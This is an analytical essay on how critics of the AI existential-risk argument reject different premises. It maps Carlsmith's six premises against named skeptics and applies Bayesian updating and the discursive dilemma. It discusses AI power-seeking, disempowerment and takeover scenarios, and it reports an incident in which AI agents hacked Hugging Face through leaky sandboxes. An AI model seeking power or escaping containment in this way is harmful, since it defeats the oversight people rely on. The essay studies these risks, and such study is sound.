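# What incompatible objections from different critics imply for AI risk arguments

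## What counts as an incompatible objection

The argument for existential risk from artificial intelligence is that people may build AI systems more capable than themselves, that some of these systems may pursue goals at odds with human interests, and that people may be unable to stop them. The result could be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Philosophers and computer scientists have defended versions of this argument since at least the early 2010s. Many people reject it, but they disagree about which step is wrong, and some critics affirm a step that others deny.

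Three such critics might each reject a different step of the argument. The first thinks that sufficiently powerful machines are not coming, but grants that they would be hostile and unstoppable if they came. The second expects them to come and doubts that anyone could control them, but thinks they will have no wish to harm people. The third expects powerful machines with bad goals, but trusts engineers to detect them and switch them off. All three conclude that humanity will survive, yet each step of the argument has the support of two of them. A listener who respects all three could see three refutations of the argument or majority support for each of its steps, so it is not obvious whether the pattern should raise or lower confidence in the argument.

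*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) reduces the case for risk to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. A survival story is a way in which one of these premises fails and humanity survives. The paper examines four: scientific barriers keep AI weak (a technical plateau), humanity bans the research (a cultural plateau), powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity (alignment), or people reliably detect and disable systems that would destroy humanity (oversight). The first imagined critic backs the technical plateau, the second backs alignment, and the third backs oversight.

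*Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, a forum post, sorts skeptics into five groups with invented names such as "Fizzlers", who hold that artificial superintelligence is not happening. Most of its entries disagree with the case for risk at one point and take the rest as given, and the post warns that this may leave out positions with several interlocking parts. The pattern is therefore neat partly because of how the post sorts skeptics. Real skeptics are harder to classify, and someone with moderate doubts about four steps does not fit clearly into any group.

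### The six premises

The most widely discussed detailed version of the argument is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It has six premises, all about the period up to 2070. The short labels below come from the philosopher David Thorstad, whose paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes part of the argument.

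1. Possibility: it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which bring power (science, strategy, engineering, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would do for those plans.
2. Incentives: people will have strong reasons to build and deploy such systems.
3. Alignment Difficulty: it will be much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
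4. Power-Seeking: some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, on the order of a trillion dollars or more.
5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
6. Catastrophe: that disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith states each premise after the first on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Alignment Difficulty, for instance, is about a world where such systems are feasible and people have strong reasons to build them. Thorstad drops these assumptions for simplicity, but they matter here because they allow someone who firmly rejects Possibility to still accept or reject Alignment Difficulty.

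The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and as sound if it is valid and its premises are true. For example, this argument is valid but not sound: every toaster is made of gold, everything made of gold can travel through time, so every toaster can travel through time. Carlsmith's argument is valid if read as a chain in which the first premise is true, the second is true if the first is, and so on down to catastrophe. Disputes about it are therefore mostly about soundness.

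A conjunctive argument succeeds only if all of its premises are true. If it has six premises, a critic can reject it by denying any one of them and accepting the other five. Many critics can therefore reject the same argument without agreeing on what is wrong with it.

### Objections that differ, cross or contradict

Many objections are different but compatible, meaning they could all be true. Katja Grace, who researches AI forecasting, listed many holes in one version of the argument (Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*), and one person could consistently believe in all of them. A single objection can also apply to more than one premise. Thorstad's paper challenges the support for both Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking in this way. Leading arguments for both premises rely on the idea that power helps with almost any goal, and he thinks the step from "power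 would be useful" to "the system would disempower humanity to get it" lacks a good defense.

Other objections, called crossed objections here, can be true together even though the critics who raise them disagree about the rest of the argument. For example, the technical-plateau critic thinks that powerful AI would be deadly but isn't coming, while the alignment critic thinks that it is coming but wouldn't be deadly. The two critics cannot both be right about everything they believe, but their objections could both be true. In that case, each critic found a real flaw but was wrong to accept the step that the other attacked. If both objections are false, each critic was right about the step they accepted, and the argument survives both objections.

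Contradictory objections cannot both be true, whatever else their authors think. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) give a possible example in *Why They Disagree*. They used several language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, and catalogued 38 mechanisms that led guests to optimistic conclusions about existential risk. In one, AI progress compounds exponentially, while competition and open-source software keep rivals roughly level. In another, self-improving AI meets exponential friction, much as science uses exponentially more resources for linear output. If both mechanisms describe the growth of the same capabilities, at least one is wrong.

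Some apparent contradictions aren't real, though. Ten speakers in the same catalogue saw no credible near-term path to superintelligence, and five argued that advanced AI would help to save humanity from threats such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. These claims conflict only if that help has to come soon. Koçak and colleagues looked for incompatible claims between optimists and pessimists but not among optimists, so their counts don't measure how common such conflicts are among skeptics.

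The term "incompatible objections" covers both crossed and contradictory ones. If two objections contradict each other, at least one of them must fail, whereas crossed objections show only that at least one critic is mistaken about something.

### "It will never come" and "it would be harmless"

The two claims in the crossed pair above, "AI will never be that powerful" and "if it became that powerful, it would be benign", are compatible, though most people would call them a contradiction. Similarly, a person can say that it will not rain tomorrow, and that the match would go ahead if it did. Someone who holds both AI claims has two reasons not to worry.

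The way critics phrase the second claim can create a contradiction between them. Suppose the alignment critic says, "I deny that if AI becomes extremely powerful, it will destroy humanity." On the simplest account in logic, the material conditional, "if A then C" is false only when A is true and C is false. Denying it then means asserting "A and not C", so the alignment critic would be predicting extremely powerful AI and contradicting the plateau critic. The plateau critic would also have to accept the conditional, because on this account any "if A then C" counts as true when A is false.

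Few people use "if" this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* gives a counterexample: an atheist can reject the claim that if God exists, every criminal will go to heaven, without giving up atheism. Egré and Politzer, in *On the negation of indicative conditionals*, propose that the basic meaning of such a denial is the weaker "if A, possibly not C", which context can strengthen. On this reading, the alignment critic claims only that powerful AI might spare humanity, and leaves open whether it will arrive. The suppositional theory, one of the accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals*, starts from the idea that a conditional judgement involves supposing something and judging under that supposition. Carlsmith's premises fit this account well, because a reader assesses the third by supposing the first two and judging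 how likely the third then is.

The claims are therefore compatible, but the reasons behind them often conflict. Thorstad argues that language models show considerable moral understanding, which makes them less likely to carry out a badly worded goal literally. He told GPT-4o to imagine itself a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This illustrates his point, though a refusal in conversation is weak evidence about what a far more capable agent would do. A plateau critic might argue that powerful AI will never arrive because language models understand nothing and only imitate text. This critic can consistently believe that powerful AI would be benign, but not for Thorstad's reason.

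Critics can reject the same premise for conflicting reasons, so counting objections by premise can make them appear to agree. Thorstad's list of ways to deny Catastrophe includes the view that improving the lives of people who would otherwise not exist does not make the world better. It also includes the suggestion that humanity's replacements might be wiser and more numerous than humans. Anyone who counts the larger number in the replacements' favor assumes that additional lives add value, which is hard to reconcile with the first view.

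Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne treat their four survival stories as mutually exclusive, but they present this as a choice of definition with no substantive consequences, so it does not make every pair of skeptics incompatible. They picture the stories as layers of protection and assess each layer on the supposition that the earlier ones have failed. If AI hits a technical plateau, alignment does not count as the survival story, though it may still be true that powerful systems would have been benign.

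### Failed arguments, false conclusions and bad policies

An objection that shows Carlsmith's argument is unsound does not show that AI is safe. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finding a flaw in an argument is no ground for rejecting its conclusion. Carlsmith applies this to his own argument. Someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives of the second premise, and systems that lack some of the properties in the first premise might seek power anyway. He therefore regards the probability that all six premises hold as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, though he writes that he would feel much less worried if he learned that one of them was false. Refuting a premise removes some support for the conclusion, and how much remains depends on the other evidence and arguments for it.

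Kendiukhov (2025), in *The statement "IABIED" is true*, accuses critics of conflating these questions. The post concerns *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and separates three claims: that the book's arguments are sound, that its title is true, and that governments should shut the technology down as Yudkowsky and Soares propose. This separation is correct and useful. Kendiukhov then asserts that the title would be true even if more than 95% of the book's specific arguments failed, because humanity would still have to solve many hard and independent problems at once. That is a further argument, and a critic may also dispute its premises that the problems are hard and independent.

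Views on policy depend on more than how likely the danger seems. A small probability of an enormous loss can justify expensive precautions, and a person convinced of the danger can oppose a particular ban as unworkable. Some well-known objections are about priorities. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) recounts that the AI researcher Timnit Gebru questioned in June 2023 how much serious attention worries about existential risk deserve. A person can share that doubt without denying any of the six premises.

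Skeptics who agree that humanity will survive may also want opposite things. According to Cappelen and colleagues, a technical plateau calls for work on less dramatic harms such as misinformation, while oversight calls for strenuous accident prevention. A cultural plateau depends on the world banning dangerous research. If accidents are what would persuade it to do so, preventing them makes a ban less likely, and safety work should try to use each accident or near miss to bring about a ban.

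### Credences and Bayes's rule

People rarely accept or reject a premise outright. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, given as a probability. A conditional probability, written P(B | A), is the probability of B on the supposition that A is true. It equals P(A and B) divided by P(A), provided that P(A) is above zero. For a conjunctive argument the probability that every premise holds is a product:

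P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5)

In 2021 Carlsmith gave his six premises probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each assuming the earlier premises are true. These multiply to about 5%. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He warned that multiplying probabilities this way can mislead, because people struggle to imagine having really learned that the earlier premises are true, and because they are generally reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, which lowers the total for a long argument.

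In a crossed pair, for example, the plateau critic might give extremely powerful AI a probability of 1% and destruction given such AI a probability of 90%, while the alignment critic gives 90% and 1%. Both then put the probability of destruction by this route at 0.9%, although they disagree sharply about both premises. Someone who accepted both objections at full strength would put it at 0.01%.

How should hearing an objection change a listener's credence? Bayes's rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

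new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a listener starts with Carlsmith's 40% credence in Alignment Difficulty, which is odds of 2 to 3, and then hears a critic reject the premise. If the critic had a 60% chance of rejecting it if it were false and a 30% chance if it were true, the likelihood ratio is 30/60, or one half. The new odds are 1 to 3, so the listener's credence falls to 25%. If the critic had been equally likely to reject the premise either way, the ratio would be one and the listener's credence should not change.

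The rule applies equally to the claims a critic accepts. If a critic rejects Alignment Difficulty but accepts Possibility, the acceptance is also evidence, with its own likelihood ratio.

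## The grounds on which skeptics reject the case

Few critics have assessed all six of Carlsmith's premises. Most attack one or two of them in an essay or an interview and mention their views on the rest in passing. Those passing remarks matter if a critic's acceptance of a premise is also evidence.

### Doubts about capability

The bluntest objection is that nobody knows how to build the dangerous systems. The computer scientist Cal Newport writes in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* that such machines may not be possible, and that if they are, many key innovations are still missing. He thinks making language models larger won't be nearly enough, and he dismisses the idea that the models will program ever better versions of themselves as an old science-fiction trope. He doubts Possibility but doesn't deny it, since he says only that we don't know.

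Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, is less dismissive than he sounds. When Cerf (2026) suggested in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* that Jordan finds the concept of superintelligence absurd, Jordan answered that it was "not absurd" but a science-fiction term. He mainly objects that the topic has come to dominate public debate, which he thinks harms young people and the technology's development.

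The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models, accepts more of the argument than the label "capability skeptic" suggests. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) writes that machines are not superintelligent yet but presumably will be eventually. He doesn't believe they are trying to take over, now or anytime soon. Even if they were, he says, someone would still have to explain how motive and superintelligence would lead to the death of every human, and he has never seen a sophisticated answer. He also complains that people who predict extinction know nothing about how wars work.

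Marcus had already conceded much in a 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Mowshowitz, 2025) reproduces his list of points where he agrees with the book: superintelligence might come relatively soon, nobody has a solution to the alignment problem, and finding one is "really, really hard". Marcus therefore accepts Possibility and Alignment Difficulty and objects near the end of the chain. His objection also covers only part of Carlsmith's fifth premise, because machines could permanently disempower humanity without killing everyone.

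Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has doubted AI's capabilities for longer. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she argued that researchers repeatedly underestimate how difficult general intelligence is. But in a 2024 interview quoted in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, she gave other grounds too. She first called the claim that AI could escape control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". Second, she thought a superintelligent system would care about human values, such as the wrongness of killing everyone. Third, she said that the focus on existential threats draws attention away from more important things. In her second point she assumes that superintelligence exists, so better AI systems would not refute it.

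### Gradual progress, slow adoption and easy alignment

Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and now runs the company AMI Labs, expects machines to become very capable and people to stay in charge of them. Koçak and colleagues reconstructed his reasoning from a podcast interview. He forecasts that superintelligence will emerge gradually and that breakthroughs will spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting decisive advantage. He also expects people to develop countermeasures, as they did for earlier technologies. If a hostile AI tries to manipulate someone, he predicts, that person's own AI assistant will be at least as smart and will block the attack much as a spam filter blocks junk mail.

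An incident in July 2026 tested part of this view, when OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun considers such incidents "totally preventable". He says that the agents did what their operators had asked, and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were leaky and badly designed. He may be right about the cause, but he also says that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity, which counts against his expectation that good engineering will keep people safe. His view depends on developers fixing such faults while the stakes are still low, and the fact that they could have prevented this one is weak evidence that they will prevent the next.

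Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, put more weight on how slowly people adopt technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and adopting those products across the economy. Hospitals, banks and governments have to reorganize their work around a new tool, which can take decades. A capable system also has little power until people give it some. They therefore recommend resilience, which means preparing societies to absorb failures and recover from them. Their argument mainly challenges Disempowerment. The July incident doesn't fit it well, because those agents broke into another company without waiting for anyone to adopt them. The argument is stronger for harms that require control over factories, armies or power grids.

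Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope dispute Alignment Difficulty directly. In *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), they argue that developers have far more access to an AI system than parents have to a child. Developers can read and change every number inside the network, and their training methods adjust all of these numbers toward the behavior they want. Parents and schools have no such access to a child's brain and still mostly raise decent people. Belrose and Pope put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%.

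However, Kraus (2025), in another review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, notes that even with access to the numbers, nobody can look at 500 billion of them and tell what behaviors they encode. Defenders of the case for risk often compare training with evolution, which shaped humans to reproduce and ended up with humans who crave ice cream. Kraus still sees some reason for hope because developers, unlike evolution, can pause, run clever tests and change course. The disagreement then depends on whether tests on weaker systems can predict the behavior of much stronger ones, which Kraus regards as unsettled.

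### Distraction from present harms

Timnit Gebru regards talk of existential risk as a diversion, and she distrusts people who invest heavily in AI companies and then warn the public about AI. Torben Swoboda and six other scholars reconstruct this view as the Distraction Argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets tech executives dominate policy discussions while advocating self-regulation, helps companies steer attention toward future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. The second is that these effects distract from the real harms AI causes today.

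Swoboda and his coauthors find little support for the causal claims. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the popularity of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation and may also have caused the worries about extinction. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. Executives signed the best-known public statement on extinction risk, but so did academics, politicians and civil society figures.

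Even if the Distraction Argument succeeds, it refutes none of Carlsmith's six premises. The paper examines two other popular arguments, which it calls the Argument from Human Frailty and the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. It reconstructs all three from remarks in the media and, by design, does not examine whether any one person holds them all, so it can't show which critics agree with each other.

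### Two meanings of "intelligence"

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept the argument's premises but deny that its conclusion follows. They use a shorter version of the argument, with two premises. The first, the singularity claim, is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

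Some skeptics argue that two premises of the case for AI risk, the singularity claim and the orthogonality thesis, are true only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The singularity claim is about general intelligence, at the human level and beyond, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given goal. An argument that switches between two senses of a word is invalid, even if each premise is true in its own sense.

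These skeptics think that using one sense of "intelligence" throughout doesn't rescue the argument. If both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful, because humans reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them, and a much more intelligent system should be able to do so too. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the singularity claim becomes doubtful. A chess program, for example, searches for good moves, but it doesn't represent anything beyond the board and has no way to start doing so.

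Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. People who fear such a system suppose it could realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. They must also suppose that it could never realize that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to allow the first two realizations but rule out the third.

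A defender can reply that the system might have the last thought and not care. It could understand what humans value and still judge any proposed change of goal by the goal it already has. Müller and Cannon consider a reply of this kind, that an AI might have moral insight without moral motivation, and answer that it would need its own defense. They are right that this adds a premise, but adding a premise can make an invalid argument valid.

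Müller and Cannon's objection also changes when applied to Carlsmith's version of the argument. His first premise lists particular abilities, such as planning and understanding what power would do for a plan, so there is less room for a word to shift its meaning. To object to his version, they would have to say that a system with those abilities would also reconsider its goals and improve them. Their objection to the validity of one version would then become an objection to a premise of Carlsmith's, either Alignment Difficulty or Power-Seeking. They grant that AI with purely instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage, and that they could be wrong about the argument as a whole.

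### Which steps each critic rejects and accepts

The table matches these positions to Carlsmith's premises. The match is approximate because the critics were mostly answering other versions of the argument, and a critic who doesn't discuss a premise does not necessarily accept it.

| Critic and ground | Rejects | Accepts | Leaves unmentioned or open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newport: capability limits | Nothing outright; doubts Possibility | None | The other five |
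| Marcus: no motive soon, no clear route to extinction | Power-Seeking in the near term; Disempowerment in the form of extinction | Possibility (eventually), Alignment Difficulty | Incentives, Catastrophe |
| Mitchell: speculation; superintelligence would care about human values | Alignment Difficulty, Disempowerment; doubts Possibility | None | Incentives, Power-Seeking, Catastrophe |
| LeCun: gradual, well-designed, correctable systems | Alignment Difficulty, Power-Seeking, Disempowerment | Possibility (gradually), Catastrophe in the form of extinction | Incentives |
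| Narayanan and Kapoor: slow adoption and resilience | Disempowerment | None outright | The other five |
| Belrose and Pope: easy alignment | Alignment Difficulty, Power-Seeking | Possibility, at least for argument's sake | Incentives, Disempowerment, Catastrophe |
| Gebru: distraction | None; disputes the priority | None | All six |
| Müller and Cannon: two senses of "intelligence" | None; disputes the inference | Possibility, and that people would lose control | Incentives, Alignment Difficulty, Power-Seeking, Catastrophe |

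Marcus thinks alignment is very hard and Belrose and Pope think it is easy, so they disagree about Alignment Difficulty. Their objections are still compatible, because alignment could be easy and extermination could also be harder than people fear. They are a crossed pair, and so are LeCun and the two philosophers, who accept the loss of control that LeCun rejects.

Mitchell and LeCun come closer to contradicting each other. LeCun relies on engineers to choose a machine's goals, which suggests that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal. Mitchell expects a superintelligent machine to care about human values. If she means that great intelligence produces good values, then engineers couldn't give such a machine just any goal, and either she or LeCun is wrong. If she means only that people would take care to build the machine that way, she and LeCun agree.

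The critics contradict each other most plainly on how warnings about extinction affect AI companies. Marcus writes that investors hand over billions more every time someone says AI will kill us all. LeCun told Forlini that such talk is bad for the industry and "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". They can't both be right about the overall effect, but the case for risk doesn't depend on which of them is right.

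Other objections only seem to conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor think safeguards inside a model are a weak defense against misuse, which is compatible with Belrose and Pope's "AI is easy to control". Narayanan and Kapoor are worried about people using an obedient model to do harm, while Belrose and Pope are discussing whether models will obey. Newport and Mitchell don't conflict either, since superintelligence could be both out of reach and benign.

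### Thirty-eight reasons for optimism

These critics are a handful of prominent people, chosen because they differ. Koçak and colleagues offer a broader sample. They used language models to summarize what each guest said about the effects of AI in episodes 1 to 493 of the Lex Fridman podcast (April 2018 to March 2026). Two models then independently broke each summary into conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third compared the results and made the final decision. The models sorted premises into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values, and added premises that speakers had left unstated. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 resulting chains of reasoning without reservation.

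The models found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. One guest can supply several conclusions. The researchers then had the models group the chains that rely on the same causal mechanism. The 87 optimistic conclusions yielded the 38 mechanisms, and the most widely shared one comes from only 10 speakers.

An appendix lists all the mechanisms under five questions:

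| Question | Optimistic mechanisms | Most widely shared mechanism | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How quickly could decisive capability emerge? | 8 | No credible near-term path to superintelligence | 10 |
| Can people engineer motivation, alignment and control? | 12 | AI lacks the drives that evolution gave humans | 5 |
| Is the risk human misuse or autonomous AI? | 2 | AI is a tool, and the danger is misuse | 8 |
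| Is advanced AI a protector or a successor? | 7 | AI will solve other existential threats | 5 |
| Is precaution premature? | 9 | Other threats are more serious | 5 |

Optimists reach the same conclusion through very different arguments, and 16 of the 38 mechanisms come from a single speaker each. Part of this variety comes from how finely the models divided the arguments. For example, two mechanisms are about AI carrying life to other planets. Two others, one on the lack of a near-term path and one on distant timelines, both include the claim that general intelligence needs breakthroughs beyond current deep learning.

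Some of the entries are about how bad extinction would be, not whether humanity will survive. In one, machines carry Earth's legacy into space even if biological humans die. In another, a speaker argues that extinction by AI would be less bad than extinction by a pathogen, because an AI would probably have some higher purpose. Someone who holds either view could accept Carlsmith's first five premises and dispute only Catastrophe.

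The catalogue also contains mechanisms that seem to contradict each other. Eight speakers say that AI systems are tools without a will of their own. Two others expect advanced AIs to have diverse and conflicting interests and so hold each other in check, which tools without a will could not do. These views are incompatible if both groups are describing the same future systems, but not if the eight mean today's AI. The summaries don't make clear which systems the eight mean.

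The study doesn't count clashes among optimistic conclusions, since it compared them only with pessimistic ones. In 82% of those 9,182 pairs, the models judged that one person could not hold both conclusions. Comparing the 87 optimistic conclusions with one another would have required at most 3,741 pairs.

### Two panels of critics

LeCun and Mitchell argued on the same side at the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, opposing the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion. LeCun argued that engineers would give future systems objectives that keep them under human control, and Mitchell argued that the feared scenarios were speculation. The audience voted only on the motion, so people who accepted only LeCun's argument voted the same way as people who accepted only Mitchell's.

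*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone will die. Many reviewers rejected this certainty, but for different reasons.

In *More Was Possible*, Collier argues against a fast takeoff, in which AI goes rapidly from below human ability to far above it. She argues that if progress is continuous, people can learn from weaker systems and will have more than one chance to get alignment right. She also says she seriously worries about superintelligent AI. Mowshowitz reports that another reviewer, John Pressman, thinks alignment is much easier than the book claims but agrees that humanity is on track to fail badly. Pressman and Marcus therefore disagree about how hard alignment is, though both reject the book's overall thesis.

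Kraus leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in a takeover, and what will happen before anyone builds one. Kraus also says that skeptics can't claim to have won the argument either, and that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. Collier, Pressman and Kraus reject a claim of near-certain doom, but a person can do that and still think the danger is large, so their reviews shouldn't be counted as rejections of existential risk.

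The reviewers disagree about what the book's argument is. Marcus takes one premise to be that any AI smarter than humans will seek to eliminate them, and replies that existing systems have shown no malice. Mowshowitz, who defends the book, answers that the argument requires only indifference, since humans destroy many things just because they are in the way. Collier says the argument depends on a fast takeoff, while Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz say it does not. If the defenders are right on both points, Marcus and Collier have each disputed a premise that the argument does not require.

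### What progress in 2026 did to the capability objections

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, independent mathematicians announced that several proof checkers had confirmed it. The fictional AI that conquers the world in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is distinguished by its ability to solve the same problem.

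The proof was part of a wider pattern of AI improving faster than forecast. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that almost everyone had underestimated it. Superforecasters, people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

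This weakens the claims that language models can only repeat what people already know and that there is no sign of more than narrow, gradual progress. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI can act competently in the physical world, and almost no evidence about what goals a more powerful system would have. Belrose and Pope's objection, for instance, is unaffected.

LeCun still dismisses the idea of an AI takeover, but he has narrowed one of his reasons. In Seoul on October 12, 2026, he said that current AI merely reproduces accumulated human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. Park (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*, a Korean news report, writes that he also called an AI takeover science fiction, arguing that current systems are not smart enough and that progress comes gradually in one field after another. The exception matters because AI systems are software,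 so a machine that is original at programming could help to build its successors.

Marcus is still calm about extinction, and for the same reason as before. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing", but argues that current AI could not have done it alone, since Alpöge guided the work for months, and that it does not amount to artificial general intelligence. His calm never depended on machines staying weak, since in 2025 he had already accepted that superintelligence might come relatively soon. He doubted whether it would want to destroy humanity and whether it could.

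## The discursive dilemma and the List-Pettit theorem

Marcus, LeCun and the other critics each have their own position, but people also talk about what skeptics in general have shown, which requires some way of combining individual verdicts. A group that uses the obvious method, a majority vote on every question, can contradict itself even though every member is consistent. Legal theorists were the first to notice this problem, in courts with several judges.

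### Three judges and a contract

Suppose a plaintiff sues for breach of contract. The defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Three judges hear the case and reach these views:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

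If the judges vote on liability, the defendant wins by two votes to one. If they vote on the two issues and then apply the law to the results, the court finds both a contract and a breach, and the defendant loses. Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, called this the doctrinal paradox. They objected that the voting method can decide a case even though nobody consciously chose it. In their view neither method is always better, so the judges should hold a "metavote" on which to use, after discussing factors such as how serious the consequences are and whether the issues are independent.

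The philosopher Philip Pettit (2001) noticed in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* that the problem can arise outside courts, in any group that decides a question by way of separate premises. It requires that a majority support each premise but only a minority support all of them. Prize committees, company boards and political parties can all get into this position. Pettit calls it the discursive dilemma rather than a paradox because the group has two reasonable procedures, each with a drawback.

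Under the premise-based procedure, the group decides each premise by majority vote and derives the conclusion from the results, so it may adopt a conclusion that most members reject. Under the conclusion-based procedure, the members vote only on the conclusion, so the group may reject a conclusion that follows from premises that each have majority support.

Many theorists use "doctrinal paradox" and "discursive dilemma" interchangeably, but Mongin (2012) argues in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory* that they are different problems. The doctrinal paradox is a clash between two methods, while the discursive dilemma, in the form that later theorists studied, is a contradiction within one set of opinions. For example, a court that votes on everything, including the law, can accept that there was a contract, that there was a breach, that a contract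 and a breach together make the defendant liable, and that the defendant is not liable.

### Three critics and three premises

The three imagined critics who back the technical plateau, alignment and oversight can form such a group. A three-premise version of the argument gives each of them one step to reject:

| | Powerful AI will come | It would be hostile | People could not stop it | All three are true |
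|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau critic | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alignment critic | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Oversight critic | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Vote | 2–1 for | 2–1 for | 2–1 for | 0–3 |

The second and third premises are conditional on powerful AI arriving, so the plateau critic can accept both. The last column is about whether the argument is sound, not whether a catastrophe will happen.

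This is worse than the contract case, because Judge C at least thought the defendant was liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give an example with the same pattern. Three workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree they should do it only if the danger is serious, the protection works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different condition, so all three vote against the purchase, although a majority accepts each condition.

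The critics' table can also describe three explanations of why the argument fails. All three critics agree that it fails, but two of the three reject each explanation. List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* describes a legislature in this position. Its members unanimously want to protect a natural habitat, one faction for scientific reasons, one for religious and one for economic. When they try to write a declaration explaining why, a majority rejects every proposed wording.

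### Why it takes at least three premises

Unanimous rejection of an argument can coexist with majority support for every premise only if the argument has at least three premises. To see this, count denials. Suppose n critics assess an argument with k premises, and let D be the total number of denials, so that a critic who rejects two premises adds two to D. If every critic rejects the argument, each of them denies at least one premise, so D is at least n. If a majority supports every premise, fewer than n/2 critics deny any given one, so D is less than k × n/2. Together:

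n ≤ D < k × n/2

This is possible only if k is greater than 2. With two premises, the two majorities always share at least one member, and that person accepts the argument, as Judge C does in the contract case.

With more premises, each one can win a much larger majority while the group still rejects the argument. If six critics each denied a different one of Carlsmith's six premises, every premise would pass by five votes to one, but the argument would fail by six votes to none. This pattern is harder to produce when critics deny several premises, as LeCun does in rejecting three of the six. If a group's members denied three premises on average, at least one premise would lack a majority.

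List also calculated how often the two procedures disagree. He considered a large group whose members judge independently and accept each premise with the same probability. If there are two premises and that probability is between 50% and about 71%, the procedures almost certainly give opposite answers. The upper limit for k premises is the k-th root of one half, which is about 79% for three, 84% for four and 89% for six. For example, if each member has an 80% chance of accepting each of six premises, about 80% of the group supports any given premise, but only about 26% accept all six.

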